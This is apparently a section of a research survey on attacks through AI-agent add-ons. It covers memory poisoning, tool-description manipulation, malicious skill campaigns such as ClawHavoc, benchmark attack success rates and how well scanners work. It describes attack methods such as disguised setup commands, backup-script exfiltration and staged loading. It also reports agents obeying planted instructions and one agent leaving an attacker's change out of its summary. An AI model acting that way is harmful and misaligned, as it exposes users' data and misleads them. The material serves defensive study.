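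Some experimental evidence suggests that such memories change later choices. In *ZoneClaw* (2026), researchers poisoned the memory of a computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran 15 trials per setting. In later sessions, the agent used the attacker's preferred source every time. In a marketplace task, the attack worked in 67% of trials when a user started the task and 53% when the task ran on a schedule. With only 15 trials, the true rate for user-started tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

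An add-on's description can also influence which tool the agent picks, without using memory. Li and colleagues say that writing a description to seem as relevant as possible is like inflating a rating, except that it is meant to influence the model. They cite earlier research in which models reliably chose tools whose descriptions were optimised for them. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) lists other tactics, such as invented certifications and false claims that a skill works faster or keeps data on the user's machine.

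Users would find this hard to notice because the task gets done and the log shows a normal call to an installed tool. Nothing in the log shows that the agent passed over a better tool because of its plainer description. Unlike the influence of a poisoned memory, this influence should end when the user removes the add-on, unless the agent has saved a preference for it.

Omitted warnings are even harder to detect, because every sentence in the answer may be true. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for a child, and an assistant that has learned to treat the game's publisher as an authority leaves out the unmoderated chat and the pressure to spend money. In NVIDIA's test, Codex actually left the attacker's change out of its summary.

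### Customisation and covert influence

Many legitimate add-ons also steer answers. A company may tell its agent to recommend only approved suppliers, and a shopper who installs a retailer's skill presumably expects to see that retailer's products. The same instruction saved in memory can be a reasonable preference or a hidden advertisement, depending on who put it there and whether the user agreed.

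Microsoft's comparison with adware gives a workable way to separate acceptable skills from covert influence. Adware remains on the user's system, arrives without clear awareness or informed consent, and repeatedly promotes particular brands. By that standard, the retailer's skill is acceptable if it discloses what it does, but it becomes covert influence if it instructs the agent to prefer the retailer in every later conversation and not to mention the preference. Consent at installation does not settle every case, because in a company the person who reads a recommendation is often not the person who installed the add-on.

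The client would therefore have to notify the user twice. Before saving a memory that came from outside text, it could show the user the exact wording and its source. When a saved preference or an add-on's instruction affects a recommendation, the client could show this beside the answer, along with any commercial interest the publisher has declared. The second notice may matter more, since users approve most prompts anyway.

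Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current agents for tracking where a stored memory entry came from. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. That may expose a weak argument, but the explanation comes from the same model with the same poisoned memory. If the client recorded the source when it saved the entry, that record would be much better evidence.

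### Inspecting, resetting and rolling back

Microsoft says most assistants let users view their stored memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is under Settings → Chat → Copilot chat → Manage settings → Personalization → Saved memories. Users can delete individual entries there or turn the feature off. Microsoft advises clearing the memory periodically and after clicking a questionable link.

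Administrators can search email, Teams messages and records of clicked links for URLs that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Microsoft publishes queries that do this in its own security products. A match shows that somebody received or clicked such a link, but an administrator still has to check whether the assistant's saved memory for that person changed.

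Coding agents keep much of their state in ordinary files, so cleaning up after a bad add-on takes longer. The order of removal matters, because a hook left in place could restore whatever the user deletes.

1. Close the agent and remove the add-on, along with any copies in other projects.

2. Check the client's settings for unfamiliar hooks, servers and web addresses, both in the project and in the home directory. Use a text editor for this, since opening the agent may run the hook.

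3. Read every instruction and memory file that the client loads automatically, and any skills that the agent has written for itself.

4. Delete suspicious entries from the memory store, then start a new session so that the old conversation is no longer in the context window.

A developer can compare a file in a git repository with an earlier commit and restore the earlier version. Files in the home directory usually have no such history, so the user needs a backup or has to start again with clean settings.

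Deleting the original false memory may not be enough either. In MemoryDojo's tuned attacks, agents often wrote the hostile text back into memory while working on later tasks. Depending on the memory system, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved hostile text included at least one of these newer copies. A user who cannot find them all can reset the whole memory, but this also erases the genuine preferences in it.

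## How well models resist hostile add-ons

Cleaning up after a hostile add-on is slow and sometimes incomplete, so it matters a lot how often models follow its instructions. Developers have made models better at ignoring instructions hidden in web pages. Hostile skills are harder to defend against, because a model that ignored every instruction in a skill could not use skills.

### Ranking instructions by source

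Developers train models to give instructions from some sources more weight than others. OpenAI researchers described one such method, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. It ranks the system message highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool results. The model trains on conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher one, and learns to follow the higher one. Meta's SecAlign method trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making it more likely to give the answer that ignores a command hidden in a document than the one that obeys it.

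Ignoring embedded instructions works well for web pages. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains an instruction to upload the user's presentation to a server, the agent can ignore the instruction and still write the summary. The same instruction is harder to judge in a presentation-making skill that the user installed, because it could be the company's backup procedure, and skills exist to provide such procedures. If the agent ignores it, the user may lose a backup, but if the agent follows it, a thief may receive the presentation. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) includes a backup instruction like this among its attacks.

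The ranking also has no obvious place for a skill. Clients typically put a skill's description in the system prompt, which has the highest rank, even though a third party wrote it. The user chose to install the skill, but the agent reads the rest of it from a file, so that text arrives as a tool result, which has the lowest rank. Giving skills the same rank as the user's messages would be closer to what most users want, but it would also give a malicious line in a skill the user's authority.

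### Four experiments and their definitions of success

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. Three teams have since tested skills, all in 2026: Schmotz and colleagues in February; Guo, Jia and colleagues in June (*MalSkillBench*); and Yang, Fu and colleagues in August (*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*). Each team counted something different as a success.

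| Experiment | What it tested | Size | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Poisoned tool descriptions, with 20 model settings | 1,348 cases | The model calls a legitimate tool to do the attacker's work | 36.5% on average, 72.8% at most |
| Schmotz and colleagues | Hostile instructions in otherwise ordinary skills | 202 pairs of an instruction and a task | The agent carries out the hostile instruction | 8.5–68.3% for plainly harmful instructions |
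| Guo and colleagues | Computer-generated malicious skills | 3,757 skills | The skill triggers its intended behaviour, or the agent detects an injected instruction | 85.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Attack commands disguised as setup steps | 5,629 runs | The agent states that it will run the command, or confirms that it has | About 96% for Gemini CLI, 72–74% for Qwen Code |

The percentages are not comparable across studies. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, carried out 62.2% of the plainly harmful instructions in Skill-Inject, but Yang and colleagues, who used different attacks and a different standard for success, counted about 96% of its runs as successful attacks.

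Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind MemoryDojo) started with 471 real attack commands from a library used by security testers. Six language models wrote innocuous descriptions for the commands, and each skill presented its command as a required setup step. The agents had 120 seconds to build a small web app and could act without asking for approval. In most successful attacks, the agent only announced that it would run the command. The researchers confirmed that a command had executed in only one of the 5,629 runs, and they attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox.

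That explanation is plausible, but it means the study measured stated intentions. Yang and colleagues call this criterion conservative. That is hard to accept, because an agent that announces a command may still reject it after reading it. The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than the one for Gemini CLI. Three language models judged the transcripts by majority vote, and their individual judgments gave Qwen Code rates of 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. One of the researchers then checked a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the votes, which led to an estimate of 70.9%.

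MalSkillBench's 85.6% is the share of candidate malicious skills that became usable test samples, not an attack success rate. Guo and colleagues needed working malicious skills to test scanners, so they ran each candidate in OpenCode, an open source coding agent. When a skill failed, a language model could rewrite it up to three times using feedback on the failure. For injected instructions, they also kept the skill if the agent recognised the injection and refused it.

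### Agents seldom recognise an attack

Most of the failed attacks in MCPTox were unsuccessful because the model ignored the hostile text, not because it identified the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. In another 18.9% of failed attacks, the model called the attacker's own tool instead of the legitimate one. Wang and colleagues counted this as a failed attack because it would be easier to notice, but it is still unsafe for the user.

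Yang and colleagues found that agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of all runs. More often, the agent never mentioned the setup step, or mentioned it and went on with the web app. In 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the step because it seemed irrelevant to the task. That protected the user, but an attacker could probably get around it by writing a step that fits the task better.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks worked best when they resembled what the user had asked for. Attacks that tried to change an input to a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average. Attacks that tried to make the model take a separate harmful action whenever the user did something related succeeded in 26.7%.

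Schmotz and colleagues tested whether agents could use information about what was allowed. They wrote 41 instructions that could be either legitimate or harmful, including the backup instruction, and ran them with a system prompt that permitted the action, forbade it, or contained no policy. Averaged over three models, agents followed the instruction in 46.8% of runs without a policy. Forbidding the action lowered this rate to 26.1%, but explicitly permitting it did not raise it (43.1%). A model that understood and applied the policies would have come close to 0% when the action was forbidden and 100% when it was permitted.

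The researchers' headline figure of "up to 80%" appears to come from the condition without a policy, where Gemini 3 Flash followed 79.0% of the instructions. The researchers call these cases ambiguous. The runs in which an agent broke an explicit ban are better evidence of a security failure.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker controls more of the skill. Adding one sentence to the skill's description raised the average success rate under a ban from 26.1% to 43.7%. Moving the harmful action into a script raised the rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful instructions, and from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous ones. In many of these cases, the agent ran the script without reading it, and training a model to resist hostile text does little against code it never reads. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 94.5% of skills with malicious code passing their test, compared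 with 75.8% of those that relied on injected text.

### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

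OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 were more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model rarely failed against attacks typed directly into the chat but failed more often against those that arrived through tools and outside content. Add-ons usually reach the model in the second way.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

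Developers test their own products and decide which scenarios to include, how many attempts to allow and which results to publish. Their figures can still be accurate, and Anthropic has published some unflattering ones, but these choices make companies hard to compare. VentureBeat examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose and found differences that matter for any comparison. Meta, for instance, reports that two protective programs, separate from its models, cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark, a result that reflects those programs more than the models.

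The Opus 5 results cover hostile text that the agent comes across during a task, but not harmful lines in a skill the user chose to install. Outside text can also be more effective when it looks like part of the task. The July 2026 attack that hid its instructions in a project's README worked on Opus 4.8, despite that model's low attack success rate in the Gray Swan test.

### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

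Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage. Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 17.2% to 50.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model.

Their evidence on size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rates for the four Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, so they did not rise steadily with size. Microsoft's small Phi-4 model had a rate of 70.2%, about twice the 34.3% of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

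The newer results from Skill-Inject do not support a general rule either. The table covers plainly harmful instructions, such as deleting all files or encrypting them for ransom. The two columns use different sets of instructions and different automated judges, so it is best to compare models within a column.

| Model | Success in a single run | Success in at least one of five positions in the file |
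|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Google's larger model resisted better than its smaller one, and GPT-5.2 resisted far better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Among the Claude models, however, the smallest, Haiku 4.5, did best, and Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than both Haiku and the larger Opus. Schmotz and colleagues conclude that robustness does not simply rise or fall with size or general ability.

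Comparisons between successive models are evidence against the claim. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the Gray Swan test, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Both comparisons cover only Anthropic's models, and they don't separate the effects of greater ability and better security training.

A likely explanation is that weak models resist some attacks only by accident. They may fail to understand a hostile instruction or to carry it out, and a benchmark then counts that failure as resistance. More able models lose this protection and need training to replace it. In 2025 many models apparently lacked that training for poisoned tool descriptions, so the claim was a reasonable reading of the early evidence, but it is a poor guide to choosing a model now.

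### What a 1% success rate means

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can become likely to succeed over many. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an attacker makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 87%.

Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how much error assuming independence can cause. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The middle column shows what the same formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

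| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for 10 attempts but far too high for 100. The formula also overestimates the success rate against Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate without safeguards was 78.6%.

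The attempts are related because they all target the same model. If it has learned to ignore one kind of attack, small variations will probably fail too, whereas an attack that exploits a gap in its training may work nearly every time. In an extreme case, a 1% average could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others. An attacker who picked one scenario at random would then have only a 1% chance of success, however many times they repeated the attack in it.

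The formula's estimate can also be too low, because it gives the 200th attempt the same chance of success as the first. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts.

For a published skill, the number of users can matter more than the number of attempts against any one of them. If 10,000 people each run a malicious skill once, and its attack has a 1% chance of working in each run, the expected number of successful attacks is 100. If the runs aren't independent, the average stays the same but the actual number is harder to predict. Anthropic says of its browser extension that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

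### Attackers who adapt

A high success rate on a fixed set of attacks is good evidence that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate shows only that it resists those attacks, and others may still succeed. Wang and colleagues took attacks that an older benchmark, InjecAgent, had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, while attacks written specifically for tool descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time.

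Attackers can also weaken a defence by adapting to it. In the memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, an attack adapted to a warning undid most of the warning's benefit. Some developers try to account for this in their testing. Anthropic, for example, tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment and combines techniques already known to work. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but it may still miss new techniques.

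Attackers can install Claude Code or Codex themselves, rewrite a malicious skill until it works and then publish only the final version. Such tests only partly capture this advantage. Schmotz and colleagues describe their own attacks as relatively simple and expect that attacks tailored to a particular model and task could do much better. Even moving the same instruction to another place in the file affected whether it worked.

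Fixed attacks also become less informative with age. Yang and colleagues expect that future models may learn to recognise the surface patterns of their published skills, and they recommend refreshing the test regularly. If attacks in an old benchmark succeed less often against a new model, the model may be more secure or may only have learned to recognise the benchmark. Fixed tests remain useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for checking whether an update has made a model worse, but they can't justify giving an agent access to anything whose loss would seriously harm its user.

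## How many public add-ons are malicious, and how well scanners find them

Published estimates of how many public skills are dangerous range from about one in 600 to more than nine in ten, mostly because researchers define "dangerous" differently. Some count every skill with a risky feature, while others count only skills confirmed to be malicious. Most of this research covers skills, but a few studies cover MCP servers.

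### What the figures count

The broadest counts come from automated audits. Liu and colleagues built a scanner that looks for 14 risky patterns, and Snyk (2026), which sells security tools to software developers, looked for eight kinds of problem. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to audit skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed rules to the text of skills. Holzbauer and colleagues collected the verdicts that three marketplaces publish about their own skills.

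For the narrower counts, researchers checked what a scanner had flagged. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of ClawHub in which a researcher validated every finding. For *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues combined their own scanner with test runs and manual audits. According to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the study by Liu and colleagues confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour. Two other sources are weaker. SpiderRating's *State of MCP Security 2026* (2026) comes from a site that grades add-ons, and Live in the Future's *AI Skill Supply Chain 169x Security Deficit* (2026) is an article that passes on figures from the antivirus company ESET.

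| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Chen and colleagues | The most popular of 2,500 from ClawHub, 2026 | Failed the audit | Over 90% |
| Marketplace verdicts, from Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, March 2026 | Flagged by the marketplace's scanners | 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% |
| Snyk | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub, February 2026 | Any security issue | 36.8% (1,467) |
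| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two other marketplaces, December 2025 | Any of the 14 patterns | 26.1% (8,126) |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | A critical issue | 13.4% (534) |
| Koi | 2,857 from ClawHub, early February 2026 | Validated as malicious | 11.9% (341) |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payload | 1.9% (76) |
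| Chen and colleagues | 138,133 from a public collection, 2026 | Risk score above a threshold | 1.75% (2,414) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 from ClawHub, 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 0.95% (627) |
| SpiderRating | 10,198 from ClawHub, 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 0.4% (42) |
| ESET, from Live in the Future | Nearly 900,000, from March 2026 | Blocked as malicious | 0.3% (over 3,000) |
| Follow-up study, from Ou and colleagues | 98,380, 2026 | Malicious behaviour confirmed | 0.16% (157) |

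Snyk, Koi and ESET sell security products, and one of the two lead authors on the study by Liu and colleagues works at Quantstamp, which sells security audits. Most of the academic teams were introducing a new scanner, which gives them a smaller interest in the results.

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" to cover deliberately malicious code, careless code, and features that could enable harm, such as broad access to files, and their scanner cannot distinguish between the three. The 26.1% therefore includes skills that are not malicious, such as those that install a software library without specifying an exact version. It also includes many skills for security testing, 67.4% of which triggered a pattern, partly because attack tools are supposed to contain attack code.

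The 5.2% figure is closer to a count of malicious skills. It covers patterns such as hidden instructions and credential harvesting, which the researchers say strongly suggest malicious intent. But the scanner rates the severity of each pattern without considering the skill's purpose. The follow-up study confirmed malicious behaviour in a share of its sample about one-thirtieth as large. The two samples differ, and some malicious skills may have shown no malicious behaviour during testing, but most of the gap probably comes from skills that look suspicious but have an ordinary purpose.

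The December figures may also be too low. Liu and colleagues left out 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they had found, because the repositories no longer existed. They point out that malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear.

### Snyk's 76 and 1,467

Snyk's audit is an example of a broad count being presented as a count of malware. Its title announces 1,467 "malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. In the text, 1,467 is the number of skills with any security issue, including a password left in a file by mistake. Snyk's reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, and the company's own table puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub skills. Other writers have copied the error, including the vendor Obot, whose blog post *The New Supply Chain Frontier* lists 1,467 malicious payloads and 76 malicious skills in the same sentence.

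*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later account by Snyk's researchers (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), includes the 76 in its summary. It reports that 0.7% of ClawHub skills contain hardcoded passwords or keys, compared with 10.9% in the original. The 10.9% may have been a copying error, because the total of 1,467 stayed the same and the original table also gives 10.9% for suspicious downloads. Neither version explains the change.

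The count of 76 is also inexact. Snyk counts a malicious skill again each time it reappears under a new name or author, and one account had published more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. Reviewers confirmed only skills that the scanner had already flagged, so the count excludes any malicious skills the scanner missed. For the same reason, Snyk's claim that its critical-level detectors catch 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills is partly circular.

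Koi counted 341 malicious skills (11.9%) on ClawHub within days of Snyk's scan. The two companies were probably looking at many of the same skills, since most of those Koi found told users to download a fake helper program, and Snyk flagged a similar share of ClawHub, 10.9%, for suspicious downloads. Snyk's reviewers seem to have confirmed only some of those flags.

### What marketplace flags mean

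Each marketplace uses different scanners, so their verdicts are hard to compare. By those verdicts, ClawHub is twice as dangerous as Skills.sh and almost eight times as dangerous as SkillsDirectory. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the scanners used by ClawHub and Skills.sh. They also ran two other scanners on both marketplaces, one from Cisco and one they built with GPT-5.3.

| Scanner | Share of ClawHub flagged | Share of Skills.sh flagged |
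|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 with the researchers' prompt | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Cisco's scanner flagged nearly the same share of add-ons in both marketplaces, so the choice of scanner explains much of the difference between the marketplaces' published verdicts.

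The scanners also rarely agree on which skills are dangerous. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and 8,402 skills were flagged by at least one of the five. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five. The results would overlap far more if the scanners were measuring the same thing accurately.

Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether flagged skills still look suspicious when compared with the project they belong to. A skill that runs commands on remote machines is alarming on its own but normal in a repository of server administration tools. The researchers randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and its repository from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged as serious, and were able to download 2,887 of them. A language model compared each skill with the README and some of the code in its repository, and 15 pairs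 remained suspicious.

Those 15 skills are the 0.52% in the paper's abstract, which is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged. The paper contains no estimate of the share of all public skills that are malicious. The sample also left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place, because it hosts its skills itself and there was no GitHub repository to compare them with.

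To check the result, two researchers reviewed 20 of the flagged repositories. Two of the repositories had gone offline, and the reviewers judged the other 18 harmless. This supports the view that most alarms are false, but the sample is small. Even if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would include none of those about one time in 20.

### MCP servers and OX Security's report

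Only scattered figures exist for MCP servers. Liu and colleagues cite an early study in which 7.2% of servers had vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed tool poisoning. Guo, Chen and colleagues cite a study that compared the descriptions and code of 10,240 servers and found that about 13% could carry out high-risk operations their documentation did not mention. SpiderRating gave a failing grade to 36% of 5,725 servers, but the grade depends partly on how well a server describes its tools. Only the 5.5% figure is about attacks rather than weaknesses or poor documentation.

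The newest figures come from OX Security, the company behind the dispute over MCP's command execution. Between July and October, OX analysed 542,207 open source components from npm, its Python equivalent PyPI, MCP servers and skills for its November 2026 report, *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that OX flagged and 26% of the flagged skills. A figure of 44% for instructions that tell an agent to send data out also seems to refer to flagged skills.

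These percentages describe what flagged components contain. The article does not say how many components OX flagged, so readers cannot use it to calculate how common malicious servers or skills are. The figures support OX's argument that text has become a separate means of attack. Code that runs on installation or import appeared in 16% of the flagged MCP servers but in none of the flagged skills, so a company that looks only for such code would miss all of those skills.

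OX also reports that 82%, apparently of the flagged servers, were malicious in the first version it observed. If so, rug pulls account for a minority of malicious servers, and pinning would seldom have helped because most had no clean version to pin. This is uncertain because the first version OX observed may not have been the first one published, and 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where OX could not verify the code. OX sells security products, and its chief executive used the report to call for a new model of software trust.

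### ClawHavoc

ClawHub was an easy target in early 2026. According to Snyk, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, and daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to more than 500 in early February. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* dates the first 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January and a second group of 386 to 31 January–2 February.

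Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. The skills were advertised as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or updating other software, and 29 of them had names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Their documentation looked professional, but the helper program it listed as a prerequisite was malware. On Macs, this was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and use to steal passwords, browser data and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. As in Cherny's ransomware demonstration, the malware was not in the skill folder.

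Reports disagree on the size of the campaign, mostly because they stopped counting on different days.

| Source | Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | 31 January to 2 February 2026 | 386 | One group of uploads |
| Koi | Early February | 341 of 2,857 | All malicious skills found, 335 of them ClawHavoc |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 | All malicious skills found |
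| Antiy CERT, from Obot | February | 1,184 | Skills in the campaign |
| Cisco, from Ou and colleagues | March | Over 800 | Skills in the campaign |

Koi's count of 824 is often treated as the size of ClawHavoc, but it includes every malicious skill Koi had found by then. Cisco adds that the 800 malicious skills it reports made up roughly 20% of the registry, though they would be under 8% of Koi's total of 10,700 skills. For 800 to be 20%, the registry would have to hold about 4,000 skills, which is what Snyk found at the start of February, so the 20% probably combines a later count with an earlier total. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's similarly high estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious.

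All of these percentages describe one marketplace during an attack, so they are a poor guide to other marketplaces or to ClawHub later on. Zhao and colleagues examined 66,157 ClawHub skills and confirmed 627 as malicious, fewer than Koi had found when the registry was about a sixth of that size. The most likely reason is that ClawHub had removed many of the earlier malicious skills, although differences in method could also have contributed. None of these reports counts victims, and a malicious skill that nobody installed counts as much as one that thousands of people used.

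### The cloned skills on Skills.sh

The campaign that Zenity found in the summer of 2026 involved far fewer skills but probably reached many more machines. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that on 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the entire real project. Skills.sh first recorded installations on 5 July, when the copied skills were still harmless.

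On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions to download and run a program. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent would open the setup document only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Because of this staged loading, the harmful instruction was usually not loaded. The downloaded program searched a Mac or Linux computer for up to 127 files, including cloud credentials and login keys, and sent what it found to the attacker. On the day of the change, the leading skill was eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

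Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The harmful version had been public for three weeks by then. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. This is a single case, but it suggests that long-established package registries have more people watching them.

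By 2 August, the skills' install counters had reached the total of 1.7 million mentioned earlier. Zenity doesn't know how many people were affected, partly because the total combines several skills that shared a repository and referred to each other. Individual skills repeatedly showed counts close to 300,000. If each installation added about six skills at once, the total would represent fewer than 300,000 installations, though Zenity does not confirm this. Some installations also happened while the skills were clean.

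The campaign also exposes a weakness in checking skills against their repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a repository that looks harmless. In this campaign, the attacker copied a legitimate project's repository, including its skills, so the skills matched the surrounding code.

### Three ways to scan a skill

Scanners examine a skill by applying fixed rules, having a language model judge it, or running it in a sandbox. Many products combine fixed rules with a language model.

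A rule-based scanner searches the files for dangerous commands, data that looks encrypted, or code that reads a credential and then sends something over the network. It is fast and gives the same answer every time. The scanner built by Chen and colleagues handles 142 skills a second. When they tested it on 266 malicious skills of their own, it caught 93% of the skills with code for stealing data, but only five of the 12 that relied on prompt injection and none of the 11 that destroyed files. The skills that destroyed files used the same commands as any cleanup script, so a rule that caught them would also have flagged many legitimate skills.

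A scan of 138,133 public skills flagged 1.75% as having risky content, but most of the skills with the highest scores were legitimate security tools. The researchers call 1.75% a lower bound on risky content because they scanned only the SKILL.md files, not the scripts. The share of malicious skills could still be lower than 1.75%, because many of the flagged skills are legitimate.

**A language model as judge.** A model can consider whether a feature makes sense for the skill's stated purpose. Network access is normal for a skill that publishes websites and strange for one that formats documents. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a presentation skill that tells the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The instruction looks routine, and many honest scripts send files over the network, so the theft becomes visible only when a reviewer reads the two together. (The address to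 which that script sends files resembles the name of the Skill-Inject benchmark, which includes a very similar attack. The skill may therefore be a researcher's test and not the work of a criminal.)

An LLM judge's verdict depends on the model and the prompt. In the comparison by Holzbauer and colleagues, GPT-5.3 flagged 27.3% of the skills on Skills.sh, far more than the marketplace's own scanners did. A judge that must reject a skill over a single doubt will reject nearly everything. The audit by Guo, Chen and colleagues begins with checks that work this way, which helps explain how more than 90% of popular skills could fail it. The judge also reads text written by the skill's author, who can try to influence the verdict.

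Ou and colleagues combine rules with a small language model. Their system first uses rules to collect evidence from the whole folder. The model then works out what the skill is for, and another step weighs the evidence against that purpose. They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The system scored 0.97 and 0.91 on two benchmarks but only 0.81 on confirmed malicious skills from real marketplaces, so benchmark scores may overstate how well a scanner works in practice. In the marketplace test, the system took about 19 seconds per skill. At that rate, scanning 100,000 skills one after another would take more than three weeks.

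A tester can also run the skill by giving it to an agent in a sandbox (an isolated machine), often with decoy credentials, and recording which files the agent opens and what it sends out. Zenity calls this detonation and used it to find the Paperclip campaign. It can reveal a program that the skill downloads from elsewhere, which never appears in the skill's own files.

A quiet test run does not prove that a skill is safe. The tester has to give the agent a task that triggers the harmful part, which in the Paperclip case meant one that required installing Paperclip. The attacker's server also has to be working during the test. The result depends on the agent in the sandbox too. When Chen and colleagues ran 150 of their malicious skills with Claude Opus 4.6, a marker hidden in the decoy credentials leaked in only one run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a larger set of skills, it leaked in 12 of 236.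 Not all of the skills were trying to steal credentials, but a tester who watched only for the marker would have passed nearly all of them. A cautious agent is a poor detector because it avoids the harmful actions that the tester needs to see. Testers can get around this by recording every attempted action and by using an agent that follows instructions readily.

Disguised skills have passed most of the scanners that people use before installation. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), for example, reports that AIR's test skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. A clean result also applies only to the files as they were when they were scanned.

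### Why most alarms are false

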